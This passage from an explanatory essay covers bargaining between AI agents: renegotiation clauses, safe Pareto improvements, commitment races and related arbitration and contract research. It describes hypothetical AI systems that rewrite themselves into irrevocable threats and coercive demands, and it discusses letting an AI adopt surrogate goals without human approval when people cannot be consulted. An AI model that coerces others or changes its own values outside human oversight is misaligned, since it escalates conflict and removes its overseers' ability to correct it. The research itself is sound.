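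Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer already knew their proposal needed such a condition, and that parties can sometimes meet it. For example, two clients who send lawyers to negotiate could sign a contract that pays each lawyer according to the payoffs in the modified game. The lawyers would then lose money from a clash that no longer hurts their clients, so they would have reason to ignore a client who asked them never to give in. Oesterheld conceded that a client might instead hire a more aggressive lawyer from the start.

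In the same discussion, another commenter distinguished between two promises the caravan could make. The first is to treat unarmed bandits the same as armed ones. The second is to work out how it would respond if all bandits were armed, and to stick to that response when they are not. A merchant who orders the caravan to resist everyone keeps the first promise but breaks the second. Kovarik agreed that the second would solve the problem, but did not see how to make that promise, because a world in which the safe version had never existed might have differed in many other ways.

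### Verifying what an agent would have done

In a program game, a player can fairly easily check how a program would have responded to a counterpart without a particular clause. For example, Bobbesia can run Aliceland's program on a copy of its own program with the clause removed and see whether Aliceland's demand changes.

Foreknowledge independence is much harder to check, because the code may not show whether it holds. A program that demands 50 looks the same whether Aliceland always wanted 50 or raised its demand from 25 when it learned about clauses. Bobbesia would need other evidence, such as a record of what Aliceland demanded before clauses were available.

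DiGiovanni's repair to Theorem 3 requires only the easier kind of check. Player 1 has to know which fallbacks player 2 would have accepted if the floor were not offered. If player 1 cannot find out, it must either offer the floor to everyone, which invites player 2 to hold out, or offer it to no one, which gives up the guarantee.

If agents are too complex to check in this way, they may rely on rougher signs, such as whether the other side has a clause at all. DiGiovanni credits this concern to James Faville and Finnveden. An agent without a clause might bargain harder against agents that have one, which would violate Assumption 4, that nobody punishes a clause.

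Suppose 40 percent of players with a clause give way when an opponent insists on Slot 2, compared with 10 percent of players without one. Player 2 has no clause and must choose between accepting Slot 1 and insisting on Slot 2. Against an opponent with a clause, insisting is worth 1.2 on average, more than the 1 it gets by accepting Slot 1. Against an opponent without one, insisting is worth only 0.3.

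Suppose player 1 is one of the players that never give way. Without a clause, it gets 3, because player 2 accepts Slot 1. If it adds a clause, player 2 mistakes it for someone more likely to yield and insists on Slot 2, and both get 0. Player 2 is drawing a reasonable conclusion from limited information, not punishing player 1 for the clause.

Player 2 could read player 1's default and see that it will not concede. But an agent that responds to such details gives others a reason to include them, just as the careful program gave others a reason to submit "always Slot 1" by yielding to it. An agent may ignore fine details to avoid being exploited.

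Withholding the fallback does not deter player 2 here, because player 2 has no clause and does not expect a fallback. The problem could shrink if many firm players added clauses, though the first to do so would be worse off. If firm and flexible players became equally common on both sides, so that 25 percent of players with a clause gave way, player 2 would accept Slot 1 from them too.

### Evidence from arbitration experiments

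Arbitration is a fallback for people who cannot agree, so experiments on it offer some evidence of how cheaper disagreement affects bargaining. *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990; published in *Econometrica* in 1992) compared pairs of bargainers under several systems. When a pair failed to agree, an arbitrator's award usually decided the division, but in some cases there was no arbitration and the pair lost everything they could have shared. The researchers drew the awards from the same distribution in each arbitration system.

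Bargainers had far fewer disputes when they stood to lose everything. They also had fewer when the arbitrator's award was less predictable, which makes a dispute less attractive to anyone who dislikes risk. Moral hazard would predict both findings.

The rules of the fallback matter as well as its cost. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose any settlement. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a proposal and the arbitrator must pick one of the two. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) reviews earlier experiments on the two systems. In the study by Ashenfelter and colleagues, the dispute rate was 10 percentage points lower under conventional arbitration than under final-offer arbitration. Later experiments found gaps of 5 to 7 points and of 12 points.

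Dorobiala and colleagues ran an experiment in which one side knew more than the other. Player B makes a single offer to player A, and if A refuses, each pays 75 cents for arbitration. The arbitrator's preferred award is between $0.50 and $3.00 if A has a weak case, and between $2.50 and $5.00 if A has a strong one. A knows whether its case is strong, but B knows only that one case in three is.

When the players submitted their final offers to the arbitrator after bargaining had failed, disputes were 15 points more common than under conventional arbitration. When they submitted them before B made its offer, disputes were 4 points less common, which the researchers treat as a similar rate. Arbitration cost the same in all three versions, so cost cannot explain the differences. The effect of a renegotiation clause might likewise depend on what the parties know about the fallback when they make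 their demands.

In the model behind the experiment, a cheap dispute can also encourage a low offer. Under conventional arbitration, the average award is $1.75 in a weak case and $3.75 in a strong one. After paying 75 cents, A can expect $1.00 or $3.00. B can offer $3.00, which A always accepts, or $1.00, which A accepts only if its case is weak. The low offer costs B (2/3 × $1.00) + (1/3 × $4.50), or about $2.17 on average, so B should make it even though a third of cases will end in arbitration.

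Suppose arbitration cost each side $2.25, which the researchers did not test. A player with a strong case could then expect only $1.50 from arbitration, so B could settle every case by offering $1.50. If B offered nothing, players with a weak case would still accept, since they would expect to lose 50 cents in arbitration. But the strong cases would go to arbitration and cost B $6.00 each, or $2.00 per case averaged over all cases. B should therefore offer $1.50, and there would be no disputes.

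In this example, cheaper arbitration increases the total amount wasted. When arbitration costs 75 cents a side, one pair in three spends $1.50, for an average of 50 cents per pair. When it costs $2.25 a side, no pair spends anything.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to renegotiation clauses. An arbitrator often awards a reasonable share, while the floor gives each side no more than it would get by conceding everything. Arbitration is also certain to be available, but a clause works only if the other side has a matching one. Both differences suggest that a clause securing only the floor would encourage disputes less than arbitration does. The experiments also don't show how AI systems would behave, or how anyone would behave if the dispute were a war.

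More frequent disputes can still be worth accepting if each is much less harmful. If a fallback reduces the harm from each dispute by 90 percent, disputes would have to become ten times as common for the total harm to match its previous level. That is impossible if more than a tenth of negotiations already ended in conflict.

### Contracts that both sides will want to change

Economists who study contracts have found a related problem, in which the prospect of a mutually beneficial change later weakens incentives now. The standard model is by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1990). *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) explains the model and proposes a solution.

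An employer hires a worker but cannot see how hard the worker tries, so the contract encourages effort by paying more if the project succeeds. The worker dislikes risk, and even a hard worker may be unlucky, so this pay scheme has a drawback for both sides. Once the worker has made the effort, the risk no longer serves a purpose, and both sides would gain by replacing the bonus with a fixed salary before the result is known.

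A worker who expects to exchange an incentive contract for a fixed salary has no reason to work hard. Suppose hard work raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 percent but lowers the worker's utility by 4 units. A contract that gives the worker 6 units after a success and −4 after a failure is just enough to make hard work worthwhile, because the pay then averages 4, which exactly offsets the effort. But if the worker expects to exchange the contract for a fixed salary worth 4, it is better not to work hard and to keep the whole 4.

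War can play a role in bargaining similar to the role of risk in the worker's contract. Both parties would like to avoid war once their demands prove incompatible, but the prospect of it may have led them to demand less. The parallel is not exact, because the worker's contract is designed to produce the right amount of effort, while nothing ensures that the threat of war produces sensible demands.

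The employer and worker cannot solve the problem by promising not to renegotiate, because courts generally refuse to enforce such promises. Attar and colleagues quote the American judge Benjamin Cardozo's 1919 ruling: "Those who make a contract, may unmake it."

Their solution is a contract that makes it expensive for the employer to propose a change. If the employer makes a new offer, the worker can privately report this to the contract, for example through a program on a blockchain. The contract then tosses a fair coin and shows only the worker the result. The toss makes the original terms either better or worse for the worker, who keeps them if they improved and otherwise accepts the employer's offer. The employer does not know the result, and on average loses so much that it is better not to make an offer. The messages stay secret until the original contract takes effect, when they become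 verifiable so that the contract can be enforced.

Attar and colleagues prove that this restores the outcome the parties would have reached if they could have committed never to renegotiate, and they provide working code for the method. But using the same method on a renegotiation clause would bring back the war that the clause was meant to avoid.

Insurers deal with moral hazard less drastically, by making customers bear part of any loss. A clause could similarly set a fallback that is better than conflict but worse than the floor. In the Scheduling Game, suppose again that player 2 thinks there is a 20 percent chance that player 1 will give way. If the fallback is a 50 percent chance of meeting in Slot 3, it is worth 0.5, and holding out is worth 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. Player 2 therefore gains nothing by holding out instead of accepting Slot 1.

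The drawback is that half of the meetings that the full fallback would have saved do not take place. Player 1 also has to guess how likely player 2 thinks it is that player 1 will give way. If player 2 puts the chance at 30 percent, holding out becomes its better choice once the fallback is worth more than about 0.14. If player 2 puts it above one third, it will hold out even with no fallback, and player 1 would do better to offer Slot 3 in full.

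## What fallbacks do and do not change about races to commit first

An agent decides when to commit as well as what to demand. A renegotiation clause limits the damage once two agents have committed to incompatible demands. But they may have chosen those demands in a hurry, each trying to commit before the other.

### Why it pays to commit early

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) attributes the rush to commit first to agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent considers only the options it has and does not care whether someone deliberately made them bad to influence it.

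Kokotajlo describes these agents as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They also give in to credible threats, because by then giving in is the better option. Concern for reputation usually restrains them. Even a coldly calculating child might refuse to hand over lunch money if paying once would invite more demands. But in a single encounter with very high stakes, reputation may count for little.

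When two such agents meet, the one that commits first gets its way. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other driver to choose between swerving and crashing. Before anyone threatens it, a potential victim can likewise commit to never giving in, so peaceful agents have reason to hurry too.

The advantage of committing first depends on what each agent knows when it decides, not on which agent acts earlier. If Aliceland commits on Monday and Bobbesia commits on Tuesday without having heard, Aliceland gains nothing from committing a day earlier. But if Bobbesia works out on Sunday that Aliceland is going to commit, it may give in before Aliceland has done anything.

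Learning about the other side can therefore leave an agent worse off. Suppose Bobbesia studies Aliceland and discovers that it will fight for 90 of the 100 units of territory whatever happens. Bobbesia's best response is to accept 10. If Bobbesia had committed to demanding half before looking, and Aliceland could have foreseen this, Aliceland might have asked for less. An agent that expects to give in to whatever demand it discovers may prefer to commit while it knows little about the other side.

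Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit first is especially intense when agents bargain by predicting each other's reasoning, without communicating. They cannot bluff, and each further step of reasoning might show an agent that the other has made a commitment, which it would then give in to. An agent can defend itself by becoming updateless and sticking to the policy it would have chosen at the outset, but this amounts to making many commitments at once, with whatever understanding it has at that moment.

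Agents that commit in haste can make incompatible commitments even if they only want to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When the two systems meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

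These two standards can easily produce different divisions. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource, and B can use only 50 of them. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds of 100 and B two thirds of 50, or about 67 and 33. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky share and B to the Nash share, their claims add up to about 117, and each regards the other as a bully.

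Kokotajlo argues that even capable AI systems might not foresee this problem and choose better commitments, because the reason to commit early is also a reason to commit before thinking the matter through. The agents would all benefit if everyone spent longer learning, but each benefits from committing sooner.

Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo does not find this very reassuring. An AI that can rewrite its own code can make irrevocable commitments more easily than a person, and may have less reason to worry about retaliation or reputation. Kokotajlo was not certain that races would be a big problem, but by September 2020 considered them one of the most important things to think about.

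### Would rational agents race?

In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky argued that races occur only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet an opponent who appears committed. Suppose two people must divide $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if refused. Yudkowsky, who considers $5 fair, would accept with probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then yields slightly less than $5 on average, so asking for $5 would have been better. Committing earlier does not help, because the response depends only on the size of the demand.

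This policy deters opponents who respond to incentives, but it is costly against those who do not. Always agreeing to the $6 demand would leave Yudkowsky with $4, while agreeing five times in six would leave him with about $3.33 on average. Against a demand for $9, he would refuse about 44 percent of the time, and each refusal would leave both people with nothing.

Kokotajlo agreed that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle such cases well, but he was not confident that the AI systems people build would be rational in this sense. Developers might take their idea of rationality from standard decision theory or game theory, which recommends the best response to whatever the opponent does. An AI might also pick up this habit early in its development, because it works well in many situations, and be caught in a race before it can change how it reasons.

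Another commenter, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that it had a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky had described what to do in one game, but the commenter did not know how to generalize that into a decision procedure. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a structural problem without a known solution, and said the example showed what properties a solution would need.

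An opponent could also use Yudkowsky's method against its counterpart, by working out what the counterpart considers fair and punishing any departure from the opponent's own standard. A counterpart who responded to incentives would then adopt the opponent's standard. Each side would be trying to influence the other while refusing to be influenced. Yudkowsky's answer was to hold out for $9 against anyone who plays this way, so that they gain nothing by it. The commenter who raised the objection replied that holding out also costs the person doing it a dollar.

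A researcher working on safe Pareto improvements argued that agents that commit to unfair demands may do so for the same reason as everyone else, to avoid losing bargaining power by compromising. On this view, they will not back down when they meet someone who refuses to be exploited. The researcher favoured leaving the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable AI systems, and making sure that something like a safe Pareto improvement is in place before it is too late.

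Kokotajlo agreed, and suggested that AI systems could put off the question too, by not thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until they had found bargaining strategies with good properties. Kokotajlo also expected bullies to gain less in a population where many agents refuse to yield to them, and was optimistic overall, but still treated the problem as a top priority.

Someone else suggested making commitments conditional, so that an agent could commit early without ignoring what it learned later. Kokotajlo replied that the agent still has to choose the conditions. It might take a long time to think of the right exceptions, and in the meantime it might learn that some opponent will threaten it regardless, and so add an exception for that opponent.

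### Backing down and falling back

A renegotiation clause is one such exception. Whether an agent can safely include it depends on what the other side gains by triggering it.

In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. The danger comes from the delay before either can verify what the other has locked in. A promise to back down if the demands conflict would avoid a fight, but it is easier to exploit than a fallback.

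Suppose the resource is worth 100 and fighting leaves each side at −50. A demands 60, and B is deciding whether to accept the remaining 40 or demand 60 as well. The table shows B's payoff.

| A's response to an incompatible demand | B accepts 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 40 | −50 |
| Back down and take what is left | 40 | 60 |
| Play a matching fallback that leaves both with nothing | 40 | 0 |

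If A backs down, B gains 20 by demanding 60 and more by demanding 90. If A plays the fallback, B loses 40 by causing a collision, because the fallback, like the payoff floor, gives B no more than conceding everything would.

As Finnveden's objection showed, B might still gamble that A is less firm than it looks. If A always fights when it is firm, B should demand 60 only if it thinks A is more than 82 percent likely to give way. With the fallback, that threshold drops to 67 percent. The fallback therefore makes A easier to exploit than if it were ready to fight, but much harder to exploit than if it promised to back down.

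### Blind commitment with a cheaper collision

A small game can show how a fallback affects the decision to commit. Two agents are dividing something worth 100. Each agent either commits to taking all of it or stays ready to yield, without seeing what the other does. If neither commits, they get 50 each. If only one commits, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both commit, each gets *c*.

If the other agent commits with probability *p*, committing is worth 100(1 − *p*) + *cp*, and yielding is worth 50(1 − *p*). When *c* is negative, the two are equal at

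*p* = 50/(50 − *c*).

If both agents commit with this probability, neither can do better by changing its behaviour. In other equilibria, one agent commits and the other yields, but two agents in identical positions cannot tell which of them should yield.

When a collision means war, with *c* at −50, each agent commits half the time and expects a payoff of 25. If both have a clause that raises *c* to 0, committing is better than yielding whenever there is any chance that the other agent will yield, and no worse otherwise. Both therefore commit and get 0, whereas each would expect 37.5 if they still committed only half the time.

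| Payoff to each from a collision | Chance that each commits | Chance of a collision | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −450 | 10% | 1% | 45 |
| −50 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| −10 | 83% | 69% | 8.3 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

As collisions become less harmful, the agents do worse on average, because they commit so much more often. This is the moral hazard problem again, applied to the choice of whether to commit.

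The same payoffs can describe a race. Suppose "commit" means committing now, and "yield" means thinking for longer and giving in if the other agent has already committed. If both take their time, they work out an even split. If only one does, the other claims everything. The clause changes what happens when both rush, but an agent that rushes alone still gets 100, so the clause does not by itself remove the reason to hurry.

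A better fallback can make the race harmless without stopping it. If *c* is positive, committing is always the better choice, so both agents commit and each gets *c*. With an even lottery as the fallback, each gets 50 on average, the same as if neither had rushed. If the fallback is worth more than 25 to each agent, both end up better off than under the threat of war. DiGiovanni and colleagues show how to guarantee a payoff floor, but that floor is only 0 here.

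These calculations assume that the agents correctly anticipate each other. Kokotajlo worries partly about agents that commit before they understand much about the situation. A clause still helps these overconfident agents, but it does not make them wait longer before committing.

### When one side sees the other's commitment

The theorems about renegotiation assume that agents commit simultaneously. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that this means committing independently, not necessarily at the same moment. Two AIs that lock in their demands hours apart can meet this requirement if neither knows what the other has done. The theorems can therefore apply to the most dangerous kind of race, in which both sides commit blindly.

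A fallback does not apply when one side commits first and the other gives in, but it can change whether the other gives in. Suppose Aliceland commits first, and Bobbesia sees the commitment before choosing its own. If Aliceland demands the whole territory with no fallback clause, Bobbesia gets 0 by giving in and −50 by refusing, so it gives in. If both nations have a fallback clause that leaves the territory empty, refusing is also worth 0, and Bobbesia no longer has a reason to give in. If the fallback is worth 10 to each nation, Bobbesia does better by refusing, so Aliceland has to leave it at least 10 to get it to accept.

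A clause can thus reduce the advantage of being first, which gives Aliceland a reason to leave it out. With the fallback worth 10, Aliceland can get at most 90, but it gets 100 if it commits without a clause and Bobbesia gives in. Bobbesia could try to prevent this by resolving to fight any nation that leaves out the clause, but it would lose 50 each time a nation left it out anyway.

In simultaneous games, DiGiovanni and colleagues rule out such problems by assuming that nobody treats an agent worse for having a clause. That assumption is harder to defend when Bobbesia can choose its whole strategy after reading Aliceland's.

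The order of moves also matters because, as DiGiovanni and colleagues point out, the first agent's decision about a clause could reveal private information to the second. For example, Bobbesia might take a clause as a sign that Aliceland's army is weak, and demand more. An Aliceland with a weak army would then have reason to leave the clause out, even though it has the most to lose from a war.

DiGiovanni's unpublished work on dropping the assumption of independent commitment still has to account for agents that broadcast their commitments early to influence what others commit to. DiGiovanni notes that if clauses are harder to encourage when one side moves first, an agent could lose the chance to use one by committing too late. Agents would then have a reason to commit early to the clause as well as the demand.

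### Commitments that leave no room for a clause

An agent that commits too early can also lose the chance to use a renegotiation clause. Suppose an AI instructs its successor to demand 60 percent, fight anyone who refuses, and never alter these instructions. If the successor later learns about such clauses, it cannot add one, even if its counterpart has one ready and both would gain.

The AI could have kept this option open without lowering its demand. For example, it could have allowed its successor to add a fallback that applies only when the two sides' demands are incompatible, and that leaves the counterpart no better off than it would have been by conceding everything. But the AI would have needed to know that such fallbacks were worth allowing, and an agent racing to commit first may not take the time to find out.

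Developers could cause the same problem with a rule that seems unrelated to bargaining. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AI systems killed everyone, nobody would be left to give approval, and the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The company could have avoided this by letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it cannot consult people.

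An agent may also keep the ability to use a safe Pareto improvement but remove its counterpart's reason to take part, for example by setting its demands before it adopts a surrogate goal.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not think this is overwhelmingly likely. Even if nobody rules them out, conflict might break out before anyone puts them in place. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to collect examples of how this could go wrong and turn them into a checklist for developers and AI systems. DiGiovanni acknowledges that a checklist may not help much if most of the danger comes from commitment races in general.

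The Center also plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out a later clause, including when a user asks for such a commitment. Other tests would check whether models suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one is clearly advisable, and whether they look for relevant information before making a high-stakes decision. Researchers would start with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and eventually to more complex simulations. They would also try simple remedies, such as having a model read material about safe Pareto improvements.

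DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much we can learn about future models from current ones. The tests focus on narrow, unambiguous mistakes because changing how a model bargains in general could have large and harmful side effects.

This work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* says the Center has posted a brief report on its first evaluations of whether models are willing to make such commitments. The update gives no figures and says a shortage of staff time is holding back progress. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for further tests and a rough account of which behaviour counts as unambiguously bad.

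Researchers have also begun testing surrogate goals in language models. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) compares how a model normally responds to threats with how a modified version responds to threats against its surrogate goal. The modifications had little or no effect on which statements the models agreed with. These experiments help assess whether developers can build a surrogate goal into a model, but they do not test whether a model would commit too hastily to using one.

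### Giving agents more time

Another approach is to delay when commitments become binding. Under the proposed Boomerang protocol, agents would register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that timestamps them. Each commitment would become binding only after a fixed waiting period, and the agent could cancel it until then.

Each agent submits its final decision in a scrambled form that it cannot change and others cannot read, then reveals it when the waiting period ends. An agent whose commitment becomes binding later can make its decision depend on the earlier agent's, but the earlier agent cannot normally do the same.

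The proposal illustrates this with a game of Chicken. A crash is worth −100 to each driver. If only one swerves, that driver gets −20 and the other gets 10. Alice commits to driving straight, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. Ordinarily they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit the decision "cancel if Alice does not", which makes him swerve if Alice keeps her commitment.

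An additional rule lets the drivers do better than this. Bob can offer to stop, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her one unit if she stops too, and he can let her decision depend on whether he goes through with it. Alice then gets 11 instead of 10, and Bob gets −1 instead of −20.

The protocol makes a crash less likely, but Alice still has the advantage because she was one second faster. It allows one race at the start to prevent later ones. Bob could also refuse to cancel, either because he hopes Alice will back down or because he wants a reputation for ruthlessness.

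The biggest obstacle is persuading everyone to use the system, because an agent that can make a credible commitment elsewhere can avoid the waiting period. A renegotiation clause does not need a shared system, but the other agent must have a compatible clause. Renegotiation clauses and a waiting period could work well together, since the waiting period would give agents time to discover and fix differences between their fallbacks.

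A more optimistic view is that sufficiently intelligent agents do not need to hurry. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) only has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment. Until then it can think for almost as long as it likes, provided it does not simulate the other side. An opponent gains nothing by threatening early if its target commits before seeing the threat.

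The post's author soon lost confidence in this argument. In a note added on 13 April, the author estimated a 75 percent chance that it worked, and worried that an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw.

The flaw concerns opponents that commit without thinking. Suppose an agent resolves to stand firm, but makes an exception for any opponent that committed to an ultimatum before realising that the agent would make this exception. Yielding to such an opponent avoids a fight, and it does not seem to encourage ultimatums because the exception excludes anyone who was influenced by it. But if many agents reason this way, those that commit in ignorance do best, so agents again race to commit first.

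A commenter argued that refusing an ultimatum can still discourage the kind of decision that produced it. If agents could profit by turning themselves into something that cannot negotiate, others would learn to expect this and refuse more often. The author thought this might better explain why races would end fairly, but was less certain than before that they would.

The author still thought another part of the proposal might work, a rule that makes the punishment for incompatible demands proportionate. For example, two sides might each commit to a share of a pie before seeing the other's commitment. Under this rule, a side that has claimed 51 percent destroys anything the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If both sides claim 51 percent, each ends up with 47 percent. Together they lose 6 percent of the pie, whereas a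 threat of all-out war could have destroyed all of it.

The extra half point discourages greed. Suppose A claims 51 percent and B claims 70. If each only destroyed the excess, B would still get 49 percent, the most it could have got with a compatible demand, so it would lose nothing by claiming 70. With the extra punishment on both sides, B ends up with 28 percent and A with 9.

Like a renegotiation clause, this rule makes a collision less destructive, while still penalizing larger demands more. But it works only if both sides have chosen something similar before they look. If A uses the proportionate rule and B has committed to all-out war over any shortfall, a two-point overlap still leads to war.
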